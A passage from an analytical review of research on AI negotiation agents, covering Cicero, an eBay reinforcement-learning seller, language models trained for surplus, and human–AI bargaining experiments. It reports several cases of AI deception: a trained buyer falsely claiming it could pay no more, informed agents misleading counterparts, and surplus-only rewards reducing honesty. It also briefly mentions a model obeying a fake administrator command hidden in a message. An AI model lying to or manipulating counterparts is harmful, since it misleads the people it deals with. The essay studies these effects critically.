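The researchers also tested persuasion directly. A model playing Turkey had one round of talks to win over six powers that all regarded it as an enemy, using a method they prescribed. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness or empathy. But the targets were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, which also obeyed a fake administrator's command hidden in a message. A person would be unlikely to fall for that, so the ranking of methods may not hold for people.

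Newer models have also played mainly against each other. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant set in ancient China, with no human players. Such experiments don't show whether current models are more persuasive with people than Cicero was.

There is therefore good evidence that Cicero is a strong tactician with a useful model of human players, but only weak evidence that it is a superhuman negotiator. No one has run the most direct test of its predictions, which would be to ask expert players to forecast the same moves from the same board and conversations. Diplomacy also makes one part of prediction easier than it is in a sale, because everyone can see the board and a program can work out much of what each player stands to gain from a move. Cicero never had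 to estimate a reservation price, which a buyer can keep entirely private.

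## Training bargaining agents against simulated counterparts

Cicero's planner assigned an explicit probability to each move a player might make. A bargaining agent that learns by trial and error can take advantage of how people behave without making such forecasts. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

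The earlier seller, whose buyers had limits of either 100 or 70, used Bayes' rule to decide to ask for 100 when a buyer opened at 60. A learning agent would try asking 70 and 100 of many buyers who open at 60, find that 100 earns more on average, and settle on the same price. Its model of the buyer is implicit in its behaviour, so an auditor who searched the program for a stored estimate of the buyer's limit would find nothing, even though the agent's offers depend on what that limit is likely to be.

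Learning this way usually takes far more attempts than researchers can make with real people, so they build an artificial counterpart for the agent to practise on. The agent then learns whatever works on that counterpart.

### The eBay agent that turns down good offers

*The Science of the Deal* (2022), by Etan Green and Barry Plunkett, applied this method to eBay's Best Offer listings. Ideally, the agent would have practised on eBay itself, but Green and Plunkett could not list millions of items or make millions of offers, as they explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2023).

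The researchers first trained a neural network on the public eBay records to imitate people. Given a listing and the offers so far, the network predicts when buyers will arrive, what they will offer and how sellers will respond. The agent then bargained against this network, which simulated the buyers when the agent was selling and the seller when it was buying. In a couple of days, the agent could face millions of simulated people. As with Cicero, practising only against copies of itself would not have been enough.

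As a buyer, the agent learned to start lower than human buyers do and to bargain for longer. As a seller, it learned to decline most first offers, especially generous ones. A buyer who opens close to the list price has revealed a willingness to pay more, and declining the offer signals that the price is firm. According to Green and Plunkett, human buyers often respond by paying the full list price. The seller doesn't lie, but the tactic could still be manipulative.

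Suppose a seller would accept as little as 20 for an item, lists it at 100 and receives a first offer of 90. Accepting gains the seller 70, and declining gains 80 if the buyer comes back and pays the list price. If the seller loses the sale whenever a buyer doesn't come back, declining is worthwhile only when more than seven in eight buyers return. Declining is less risky in practice, because a disappointed buyer can make another offer and other buyers may turn up. The agent also treated offers as a sign of how desirable the item was, while human sellers tended to ignore that information.

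The agent sold more items than human sellers did, at higher prices, and bought more items than human buyers did, at lower prices. In their 2023 account, Green and Plunkett call the improvement meaningful but give no figures, and they found that simple tactics a person could copy would achieve most of it. They compared the agent with how people normally bargain on eBay, not with expert play. Its opponents were simulated, and they mention no trial with live eBay users.

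A small error in the simulation can change which tactic is best. In the example, if 90% of simulated buyers come back and pay 100, declining earns 72 on average and the agent learns to decline. If only 80% of real buyers would come back, declining earns 64 on average, and the seller should have accepted the offer of 90.

One likely source of error is that the records show whether an offer came with a message, but not what the message said. If polite messages tend to win acceptances and rude ones refusals, the network has no data on that difference and can only accept some of the time and refuse the rest. Messages do seem to affect outcomes. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) studied what happened in May 2016, when eBay's German site first let buyers and sellers attach messages to offers on the website but not in the mobile app, which provided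 a comparison group. Among people who used messages, doing so raised the chance of a deal by 8 percentage points. The effect grew over four weeks, apparently because regular sellers learned what to write.

The missing text could also make the agent's preferred tactic look more effective than it is. Sellers in the records chose which offers to decline, and some who declined a generous offer may have explained courteously that the price was firm. If their buyers came back because of the explanation, the network would attribute their return to the refusal alone, since it has no record of what the sellers wrote.

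Offers that people never make cause a different problem. During training, an agent will try unusual actions, such as offering $0 for an item. Any human seller would refuse, but the records contain no $0 offers, so the network might respond in any way. If it sometimes accepted, the agent could learn to make such offers. Green and Plunkett avoided this by restricting the agent to offers that were common in the data. This mostly worked because eBay's three-offer limit keeps negotiations short. In longer negotiations, an agent would soon reach situations with no human precedent.

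### A language model rewarded for its share of the gain

Language models can practise bargaining in words as well as numbers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, to bargain as a buyer. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software blocked it from selling below its price limit. They used 802 products from Amazon listings for training and held back 128 for testing. Each side could speak up to six times and knew only its own limit.

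When the two sides agreed on a price *p*, the buyer's reward was

*R* = (*b* − *p*) / |*b* − *s*|,

where *b* is the buyer's limit and *s* the seller's. If there is a zone of possible agreement, this is the buyer's share of the surplus: 1 if the price equals the seller's limit and 0 if it equals the buyer's own. If there is no zone, any deal puts the price above the buyer's limit and the reward is negative, with a floor of −1. Ending without a deal earned 0, and offering more than the limit earned −1 outright. The buyer never saw *s*, but its reward depended on *s*, so over thousands of negotiations it could learn how far sellers would usually go.

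Liu and colleagues describe four phases over 60 rounds of training, each with 512 negotiations. The untrained model opened close to its own limit. In the first dozen rounds it learned to open much lower, which won better prices. It then began to open too low, and from about round 12 to round 20 many negotiations ended in deadlock. Over the next ten rounds it raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered. In the final phase its opening offers fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. Conversations also grew longer, and the researchers attribute the improvement to persuasion.

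On the held-back products, the trained buyer did much better than far larger models that had the same instructions but no such training.

| Buyer | Average reward | Ended in a deal | Share of surplus when a deal was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (1 trillion) | 0.34 | 91% | 37% |
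| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning (671 billion) | 0.32 | 92% | 33% |
| Qwen3 before training | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |

The comparison favours the trained buyer, which had already bargained about 30,000 times with the model that played the seller. A fairer test used GPT-5.4 as the seller, a model the buyer had never bargained with. The trained buyer's average reward fell to 0.41 and a quarter of its negotiations ended without a deal, but a GPT-5.4 buyer earned only 0.18. These figures are less certain than those in the table, because the paper also gives 0.41 as the trained buyer's share in completed deals, which should be higher than its average reward when a quarter of negotiations earn nothing. If 0.41 is really the share in completed deals, the average rewards would be about 0.31 for the trained buyer and 0.17 for the GPT-5.4 buyer, which is still a large gap.

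Some of its skill therefore carried over to a different model. But the products came from the same set of listings, so the buyer may partly have learned the typical gap between list prices and sellers' limits. That would help against any seller in this test but might not help elsewhere.

A published example of bargaining over a bottle of cologne listed at $70 shows how the buyer talks before and after training. The buyer's limit was $56 and the seller's was $23.24. The untrained model offered $50, then told the seller that $56 was its maximum and paid that. The trained model opened at $10, saying it was "really tight on budget", and then offered $25. It next offered $30 and told the seller, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus.

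The buyer's claim that it could go no higher was false, since it could have paid $26 more. The lie seems to have worked, as the seller's private reasoning gave the buyer's claimed cap of $30 as one reason to accept. The reward did not penalise lying, but not all of this behaviour came from training. The instructions included a sample message in which a buyer pleads a tight budget and offers $10, and the buyer's own line about its budget was close to a copy. The seller also bluffed, saying it could not go below $30 when its limit was lower. It was briefly confused about whether $25 was more than $23.24.

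Liu and colleagues did not count false claims, so we cannot tell from a single transcript whether training made them more common. They also did not test a buyer that could send only prices, which would help show how much the words contributed. Lower opening offers and more patience might explain much of the gain, as they did for the eBay agent.

The trained buyer also held firm against sellers who acted unpleasant or pitiful. When the seller was told to beg desperately for a higher price, the buyer's reward was 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. The researchers present this as robustness against emotional manipulation. It would seem less admirable if the seller were really desperate, and the reward does not train the buyer to treat the two cases differently.

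Most people would meet such an agent as a seller. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a model of the same size to sell several products to several simulated buyers. In one test, the trained seller captured about 50% of the available surplus, compared with 37% for Kimi-K2.6, a trillion-parameter model. It sold 71% of the items, compared with 75% for Kimi-K2.6, so some of the extra profit came with lost sales.

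### Sorting buyers with falling prices

A seller can also find out what buyers will pay by starting high and coming down. Suppose again that buyers' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the item costs the seller 20. The seller asks for 90, then 70, then 50. If each buyer accepts the first price within their limit, a tenth of buyers pay 90, a fifth pay 70 and another fifth pay 50. The seller earns 23 per buyer, compared with 16 from the best firm price, without estimating anyone's limit. But as Riley and Zeckhauser's result implies, this works only when enough buyers fail to anticipate the reductions. If they all wait for the price of 50, the seller earns only 15 per buyer.

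Bergemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in a tournament among five leading models of 2025: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then came down faster than any other seller, giving up about 55% of the distance to its limit each round. It won 77% of the surplus when it made a deal, and it made one in 96% of the negotiations where one was possible. All the models had instructions that recommended ambitious opening offers, but o3 applied this advice more strongly.

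The results only partly support Bergemann and colleagues' interpretation of this as price discrimination, with the falling offers revealing each buyer's willingness to pay. As a seller, o3 won 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% from a copy of itself. Both buyers faced the same items, so the difference must come mainly from how firmly they bargained, not from their limits. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer and got the smallest share of the surplus and the fewest deals. The falling offers therefore sorted buyers at least partly by stubbornness, and a person with a modest limit who dislikes haggling might pay more than a richer person who enjoys it.

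The tournament also included 200 items per pairing with no zone of possible agreement, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off than no deal. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. A strong bargainer can evidently pressure a weaker model into such a deal even when the weaker model's instructions forbid it.

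The same researchers then tried to train two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the first stage, the models imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. In the second, they practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. The two stages had opposite effects, as these results against GPT-4.1 show.

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
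|---|---|---|---|
| Share of surplus, 8-billion model as buyer | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| Possible deals completed, 14-billion model as seller | 97% | 49% | 99% |

After learning by imitation, the models held out for good terms but often lost the deal. Reinforcement learning then made them more likely to close. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which included the share of surplus but was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a loss. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model, as a seller, went back to making losing deals at least as often as before training.

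This explanation is probably incomplete, because the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained also earned nothing for walking away, yet it became a much harder bargainer. But their reward penalised losing deals and was based mainly on the surplus, whereas in the other study up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points were for producing valid commands and making consistent offers. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but an agent's toughness evidently depends on details of training that a customer would never see.

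### Whether the skill carries over to people

None of the language models in the experiments above bargained with a person. This matters because there is good evidence that models playing customers don't behave like real customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in a standard test of customer-service agents, a part normally played by a language model. They compared these people with 31 simulators on 165 airline and shopping tasks.

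The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they adjusted instead of objecting. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to human users, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. Agents also completed more tasks with simulated customers than with human ones. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people, so the problem may persist as models improve. The tasks involved no haggling, and the human participants were acting out assigned roles, so the size of the gap in bargaining is unknown.

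A simulated counterpart who is too agreeable would make a trained agent look stronger than it is. A real seller might take an offer of $10 for a $70 cologne as an insult and stop replying. Real people may also lack the fixed limits that researchers build into simulated ones. Most of the eBay sellers whom Cotet and colleagues studied seemed to have no such limits. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), by contrast, forces its simulated buyers to stay within a set budget so that the seller trains against rational opponents. An agent trained on fixed limits has had no practice with people whose limits shift, and it might do worse with them or find them easier to push.

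The eBay agent has an advantage here because its simulated people were based on records of real people. But those records show how people bargained with each other in 2012 and 2013. If many sellers began to decline generous offers, buyers would have reason to make lower opening offers, and the tactic would lose some of its value.

Trained policies can fail even when every participant is a program. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* describes a 2026 tournament of software negotiators in which a policy trained only on isolated negotiations found far fewer partners once rival agents were competing for the same customers. Training against rivals fixed that, but the new version failed because some of the numbers it received in use differed from those it had seen in training. Neither fault would have appeared in a test with one buyer and one seller.

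There is some evidence, however, that practice against a program can improve an agent's results with people. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) trained agents on 5,808 written negotiations between people, then had them practise against each other, returning regularly to the human examples so that their language stayed recognisable. When these agents negotiated with people, they did better than versions that had only imitated the examples. The comparison was between two versions of an early agent, so it doesn't show whether either could beat a skilled human negotiator.

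## Whether language models use what they infer about the other side

Agents trained by trial and error keep their model of the counterpart implicit, but general-purpose language models can write out their reasoning before they make an offer. Researchers can then compare what a language model concluded about the other side with the truth and with the deal that followed. This lets them distinguish how accurately it infers the other side's position from how well it uses that inference to get a better deal. Suppose a buyer will pay at most 100. A seller who correctly estimates this limit but settles for 55 earns 20 less than one who guesses 80 and holds out for 75.

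### Informed sellers who did worse

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B bargain over a car. A deal had ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. The researchers gave each side its own random weights for these terms and scored every deal for each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (that side's ideal).

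In three of the four conditions, one or both agents also received a list ranking the other side's preferences as critical, important or flexible. The list came with advice on exploiting it, such as offering just enough for the other side to accept. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
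| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informed buyers gained almost nothing. Informed sellers did worse than uninformed ones, while the buyers facing them did better. Those buyers' improvement is well outside the margin of error, but the sellers' loss is less certain. The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If each failed negotiation counts as zero, the buyers' improvement disappears (0.56 against 0.57) and the sellers' score falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

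Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract from each agent's reasoning which terms it thought the other side cared about, and in which direction. They counted a claim as correct if the term was among the other side's five most important and the direction was right. Informed buyers were more than 70% accurate by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers improved more slowly. The informed agents had the answers in their prompts, so their accuracy largely shows that they had read the list. Uninformed agents also beat chance, so they inferred something from the conversation alone.

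To find out where the advantage was lost, the researchers took two measurements each time an agent revised its offer. The first is the concession, which adds up the agent's moves towards what it thought the other side wanted:

*c* = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ)

Here Δ is the change in the offer on one term, and *d* is +1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of that term and −1 if it thinks the other side wants less. The second quantity is the agent's own gain, *g*, the average change on its top priorities, with changes in its favour counted as positive.

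Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in value, and thinks the buyer wants faster delivery. The seller shortens the delivery time by a fifth of the possible range and raises the price by a tenth. Its concession is 0.2 and its own gain is 0.05, the average of 0.1 for the price and 0 for the unchanged trade-in value. If it had left the price alone, the concession would still be 0.2 but its own gain would be zero.

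The agents mostly did the latter. Their own gain from a concession was typically near zero or negative, and when only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return. Sellers usually moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers held back, so a seller with a list of the buyer's wishes mainly used it to choose what to give away. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers did not get a noticeably higher price in return for giving way on the model or interior.

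In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. This looks like anchoring, but the researchers did not vary the opening prices at random, so they could not measure the effect of anchoring directly.

As a remedy, Cosentino and colleagues then had both agents name a term to concede, a term to demand in return and a package combining the two before each offer. When both sides were informed, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and brought the deals no closer to efficiency, the point at which neither side can gain without the other losing. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories in return for cutting the allowance to $5,000. Each package made sense on its own, but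 the two moved the allowance in opposite directions.

A repeat with DeepSeek-R1 gave a similar result. When only the seller was informed, buyers gained 0.070 and sellers gained nothing. Both models are now well behind the best models. The instructions may also have contributed, since they told both sides that making a deal was important and that they should not let the perfect be the enemy of the good, which might well lead a seller to make concessions.

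### When knowing the limit is a disadvantage

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) told some agents the other side's limit, which the preference lists did not include. Uninformed agents knew only the range from which that limit was drawn. The agents negotiated over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named a price at the same moment and sent a message. As soon as the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

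Standard theory predicts that the informed side will win most of the surplus. In all five models, the uninformed side won more.

| Model | Seller's share when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 64% |

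Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that the informed side conceded towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening price. One possible reason is that an informed seller asks for less because it knows it cannot get more than the buyer's limit, while an uninformed buyer bargains harder because it can bid below the seller's limit without realising it.

The informed agents also tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 rated each one's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), with 2 for withholding information without lying. The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, mostly because of misleading claims and strategic silence rather than outright lies. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, averaging 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale where 2 meant weighing claims critically, but the informed agents did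 not get better deals by misleading them. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for these ratings, and it was also one of the five models tested.

Rewarding a small model, Qwen3-8B, for its share of the surplus during training made it a more effective but less honest negotiator. Trained buyers, who were told the seller's limit, lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and trained sellers, who were told the buyer's limit, raised it by 35% to 47%. Honesty ratings fell in both roles, by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

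The trained cologne buyer that falsely said it could go no higher was only one example. These ratings are better evidence that rewarding an agent only for surplus can make it less honest. But an auditor who reads only the messages might miss the change. In one comparison, the model's messages were almost equally bland before and after training, while its offers went past the other side's limit.

### Scoring the estimate apart from the deal

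When two language models bargain, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from one model's weakness or the other's unpredictability. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which the counterpart is a program with fixed rules. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but does not influence them.

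In TERMS-Bench, each counterpart has three hidden traits: its limit, how urgently it wants a deal, and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent under test reports its estimate of all three as it bargains. The benchmark averages the errors in these estimates into one score and separately records the share of the surplus the agent wins. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 models through the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no zone of possible agreement.

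| Agent | Share of surplus | Error in estimates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60% | 0.212 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 0.242 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 0.251 |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance each time | 39% | none made |

Of the 13 models, Grok 4.20 estimated its counterparts most accurately but ranked ninth for surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated them least accurately and ranked fifth. The combined error score may exaggerate this mismatch between accuracy and surplus, because most of the error was in estimating the counterpart's stance, which probably affects the price less than the counterpart's limit does.

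The leading models' estimates did not improve over ten rounds of bargaining, and some models' estimates got worse. All 13 models also won less when the counterpart's wording reflected its true stance than when the wording revealed little, although a skilled human negotiator would hope to profit from such cues. The difference was between 1 and 6 percentage points and statistically clear for nine models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly language led the agents to concede too much and that pressure led to erratic decisions.

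The researchers then gave some agents better information to see how far it would close the gap between their results and those of a near-optimal policy for this simulator. In one version, they gave agents the correct probabilities for the hidden traits, calculated by Bayes' rule after each round. This closed only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Revealing the actual traits helped much more. Claude Opus 4.7 then did better than the reference policy, Grok 4.20 roughly matched it, and only the much weaker GPT-4o-mini still fell far short. So the stronger models could use a known limit but had trouble acting on an uncertain one, which is what a negotiator usually has. This is not settled, because Zhang and colleagues also report tests in which revealing hidden information closed only a limited part of the gap.

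Claude Opus 4.7 benefited from knowing the counterpart's limit in TERMS-Bench but not in *Used Car Salesbots?*, and the set-ups differed in at least two ways. Zhang and colleagues set each model's reasoning effort to the maximum, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues left extended reasoning off for the Claude models to save money. TERMS-Bench's counterpart tends to move towards its limit by formula, whereas a language model may stick to an extreme opening offer. Reasoning alone cannot explain the difference, because GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering in *Used Car Salesbots?* and still did worse when it knew the limit.

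### Patience, provider and habit

An agent can also win more of the surplus for reasons that have little to do with understanding its counterpart. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over wholesale contracts that specified a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether customer demand was high or low. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

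The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side acts in its own best interest given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. In this equilibrium, a seller who moves first offers a contract that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer answers with a counteroffer, so the reply reveals the buyer's type. Bargainers who followed the equilibrium would need 1.25 rounds on average. The models took about three in the main experiment, where each model bargained with itself. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time. They secured 95% of the possible gain if delay doesn't reduce the deal's value, but 66% if each round of delay does, compared with 96% in the equilibrium.

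The patience that Liang and Xu wrote into the prompts, which both sides could see, had the biggest influence on who gained. It accounted for about 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. Patience also determines the split in Rubinstein's model, but there it reflects how much each side actually loses by waiting. A company can instruct its software to bargain as if it would lose almost nothing by waiting.

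The next most important factor was which company had made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to the other two companies' leading models, although it reached efficient deals about as well as they did. In 19% of negotiations, the three least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, while the three most capable never did. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the figures for particular companies may no longer hold.

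In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in a house sale. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer's limit was $235,000 and the seller's was $225,000. Human pairs from an earlier study settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the limits. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at about $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. These prices favored the model playing the buyer, mainly because the sellers negotiated poorly. Some sellers revealed their limit early despite instructions not to.

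Shah and colleagues then gave one or both sides better alternatives or tighter deadlines. When the prompt included details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer had the stronger position. The researchers conclude that people adapt to the situation while models anchor at the edges of the bargaining zone. But the human results cover only the basic scenario, so they do not show how people would respond to a change in bargaining power.

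The four models were also small, and others have long since overtaken them. Shah and colleagues claimed too that better models do not negotiate better, but this has not held up. On TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 won more than three times as much of the surplus as GPT-4o-mini.

### What newer models do with a known limit

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (July 2026) still described language models as often failing to exploit the other side's limit even when they knew it. The benchmark therefore uses a harsher, rule-based counterpart. If an agent reveals its limit, the counterpart offers exactly that limit and refuses to move.

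Some newer models need no such rules. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten models in November 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one experiment, two copies of a model bargained over a single price, and the last message could only accept or refuse. When there were only two messages, the opener in effect made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. GPT-5.1 sellers who opened won 69% of the surplus when both sides knew only whether a deal was possible, and 97% when both knew each other's exact price limits. GPT-6 Sol's deals were also extremely one-sided when both limits were known. Such one-sided splits are close to what theory predicts for fully informed bargainers.

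With six messages, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the surplus much more evenly. The opener still had the last offer and could in theory have demanded nearly everything, so these models did not use all of their bargaining power. Grok 4.7 did use it, and its sellers won 99% of the surplus when they opened and 17% when the buyer opened.

Erdogan and colleagues also had agents trade several goods, knowing either each other's exact values for the goods or only each other's rankings of them. In markets that gave the second agent more room to profit at the first one's expense, knowing the exact values led GPT-6 Sol to make more than twice as many counteroffers that increased its own gain but shrank the total. The second agent's gain rose by 11% of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 instead used the exact values to find trades that left both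 sides better off.

Some late-2026 models therefore use knowledge of the other side to increase their own gains, which Qwen3-235B rarely managed. But in these comparisons both sides had the same information. When only one side knew the exact limits, an informed agent that moved second could still end up with less than its uninformed counterpart.

The models in that study were also given the values and did not have to infer them. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models haggled with simulated suppliers whose lowest price they did not know, and none reached it. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.81 on a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50.

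There is even less evidence about the most capable public models. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 39 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, play more than 28,000 rounds of a bargaining game in which each side's values were private. They ranked the models by their results against each other but did not score the models' estimates of the other side. A model could rank highly because it read its opponents well or because it conceded little, so it remains unclear whether the gap between what models infer and what they use persists in the strongest models.

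## How people behave and fare when they bargain with AI

The terms that an AI negotiator can get from a person depend partly on reactions such as taking offence, losing patience or wondering whether the other side knows more. These reactions are absent when two copies of a language model bargain, so the evidence has to come from experiments in which people do the bargaining. Such experiments are much rarer than tournaments between models, and most of them study how people respond to a machine rather than how well the machine models people.

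### A hundred points and three chances to agree

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 students in Osaka divide 100 points with either another student or GPT-5.4. The first player proposes a split. The second player can accept it or make a counterproposal, which the first player can accept or answer with a final offer. If the second player refuses the final offer, both get nothing. With each new stage, points keep only 60% of their value for the first player and 40% for the second.

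If both players cared only about money, they would settle at once. In the third stage, the first player could claim all 100 points. In the second stage, the first player would refuse anything below 60, since 100 points in the third stage are worth 60 to them in the second. That leaves at most 40 for the second player, and 40 points in the second stage are worth 16 to the second player at the start. So the first player should open by offering 16. Of the 390 opening offers that people made, only two were that low.

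The students played ten rounds in one of three groups. Students in the first group bargained with each other. Those in the second bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not count towards anyone's pay. Those in the third also bargained with GPT-5.4, but its points could count towards another student's pay, because each student had a 50% chance of receiving the earnings of an AI that had played someone else.

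| Measure | Against a person | Against AI, nobody else gains | Against AI, another person may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among people's 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Rounds without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Average points earned by people moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
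| Average points earned by people moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and far fewer proposed an even split. They accepted unequal offers from the AI about as often as from a person, but they accepted nearly all of the AI's unequal offers when its earnings might go to another student.

Fu and colleagues suggest that refusing an unfair offer feels different when it might cost another person money. The difference in acceptance is clear, but this explanation is less certain. To avoid hinting at the behaviour they expected, the researchers told students only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings. Students had to work out for themselves that the same was true of others. Many said afterwards that the rule had little effect on their decisions. A shop's bargaining bot also earns money for people, but customers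 may feel less sympathy for a company's owners than for a fellow student in the same room.

Averaged over the two roles, the students earned about 46.5 points per round against GPT-5.4 when nobody else stood to gain, compared with 44.7 against each other. This was partly because fewer rounds against GPT-5.4 ended without a deal.

GPT-5.4 was also generous. It opened with exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. When it refused a student's opening offer in the second group, it countered by offering the student 58 points on average. That left it with 42 points, worth about 17 after the delay. In all 20 such cases, its counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it had refused.

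The model had the rules of the game but no strategic advice and no memory of earlier rounds. An agent that tried to find each student's limit would have behaved differently. For example, Cliff-Edge, the older program that lowered its offer after every acceptance, would soon have offered less than 40. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat a machine than of what a machine could get from people by modelling them.

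With practice, people lowered their opening offers by about a point per round and became more willing to accept unequal offers. In the last five rounds, they accepted such offers significantly more readily from the AI than from a person. Students who had bargained with the AI also reported less anger and disappointment. Fu and colleagues suggest that people see a low offer as less deliberate when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person. If so, a company could get fewer refusals by making a low offer through software than through a salesperson.

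### Whether people are harder or softer on a machine

Other experiments, several of which use the one-offer ultimatum game, have had inconsistent results. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. Their behaviour also generally did not depend on whether the algorithm imitated people or maximised its own gains, or on whether the researchers explained how it worked. But people were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings benefited a human.

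Borthakur and co-authors (2025), whose work Fu and colleagues summarise, had people play several rounds of the ultimatum game and found that they rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found nearly the opposite. Consumers resisted a worse-than-expected offer less when it came from an AI, which fits Sanfey's older result with computer opponents. They also gave an AI less credit than a person for a better-than-expected offer.

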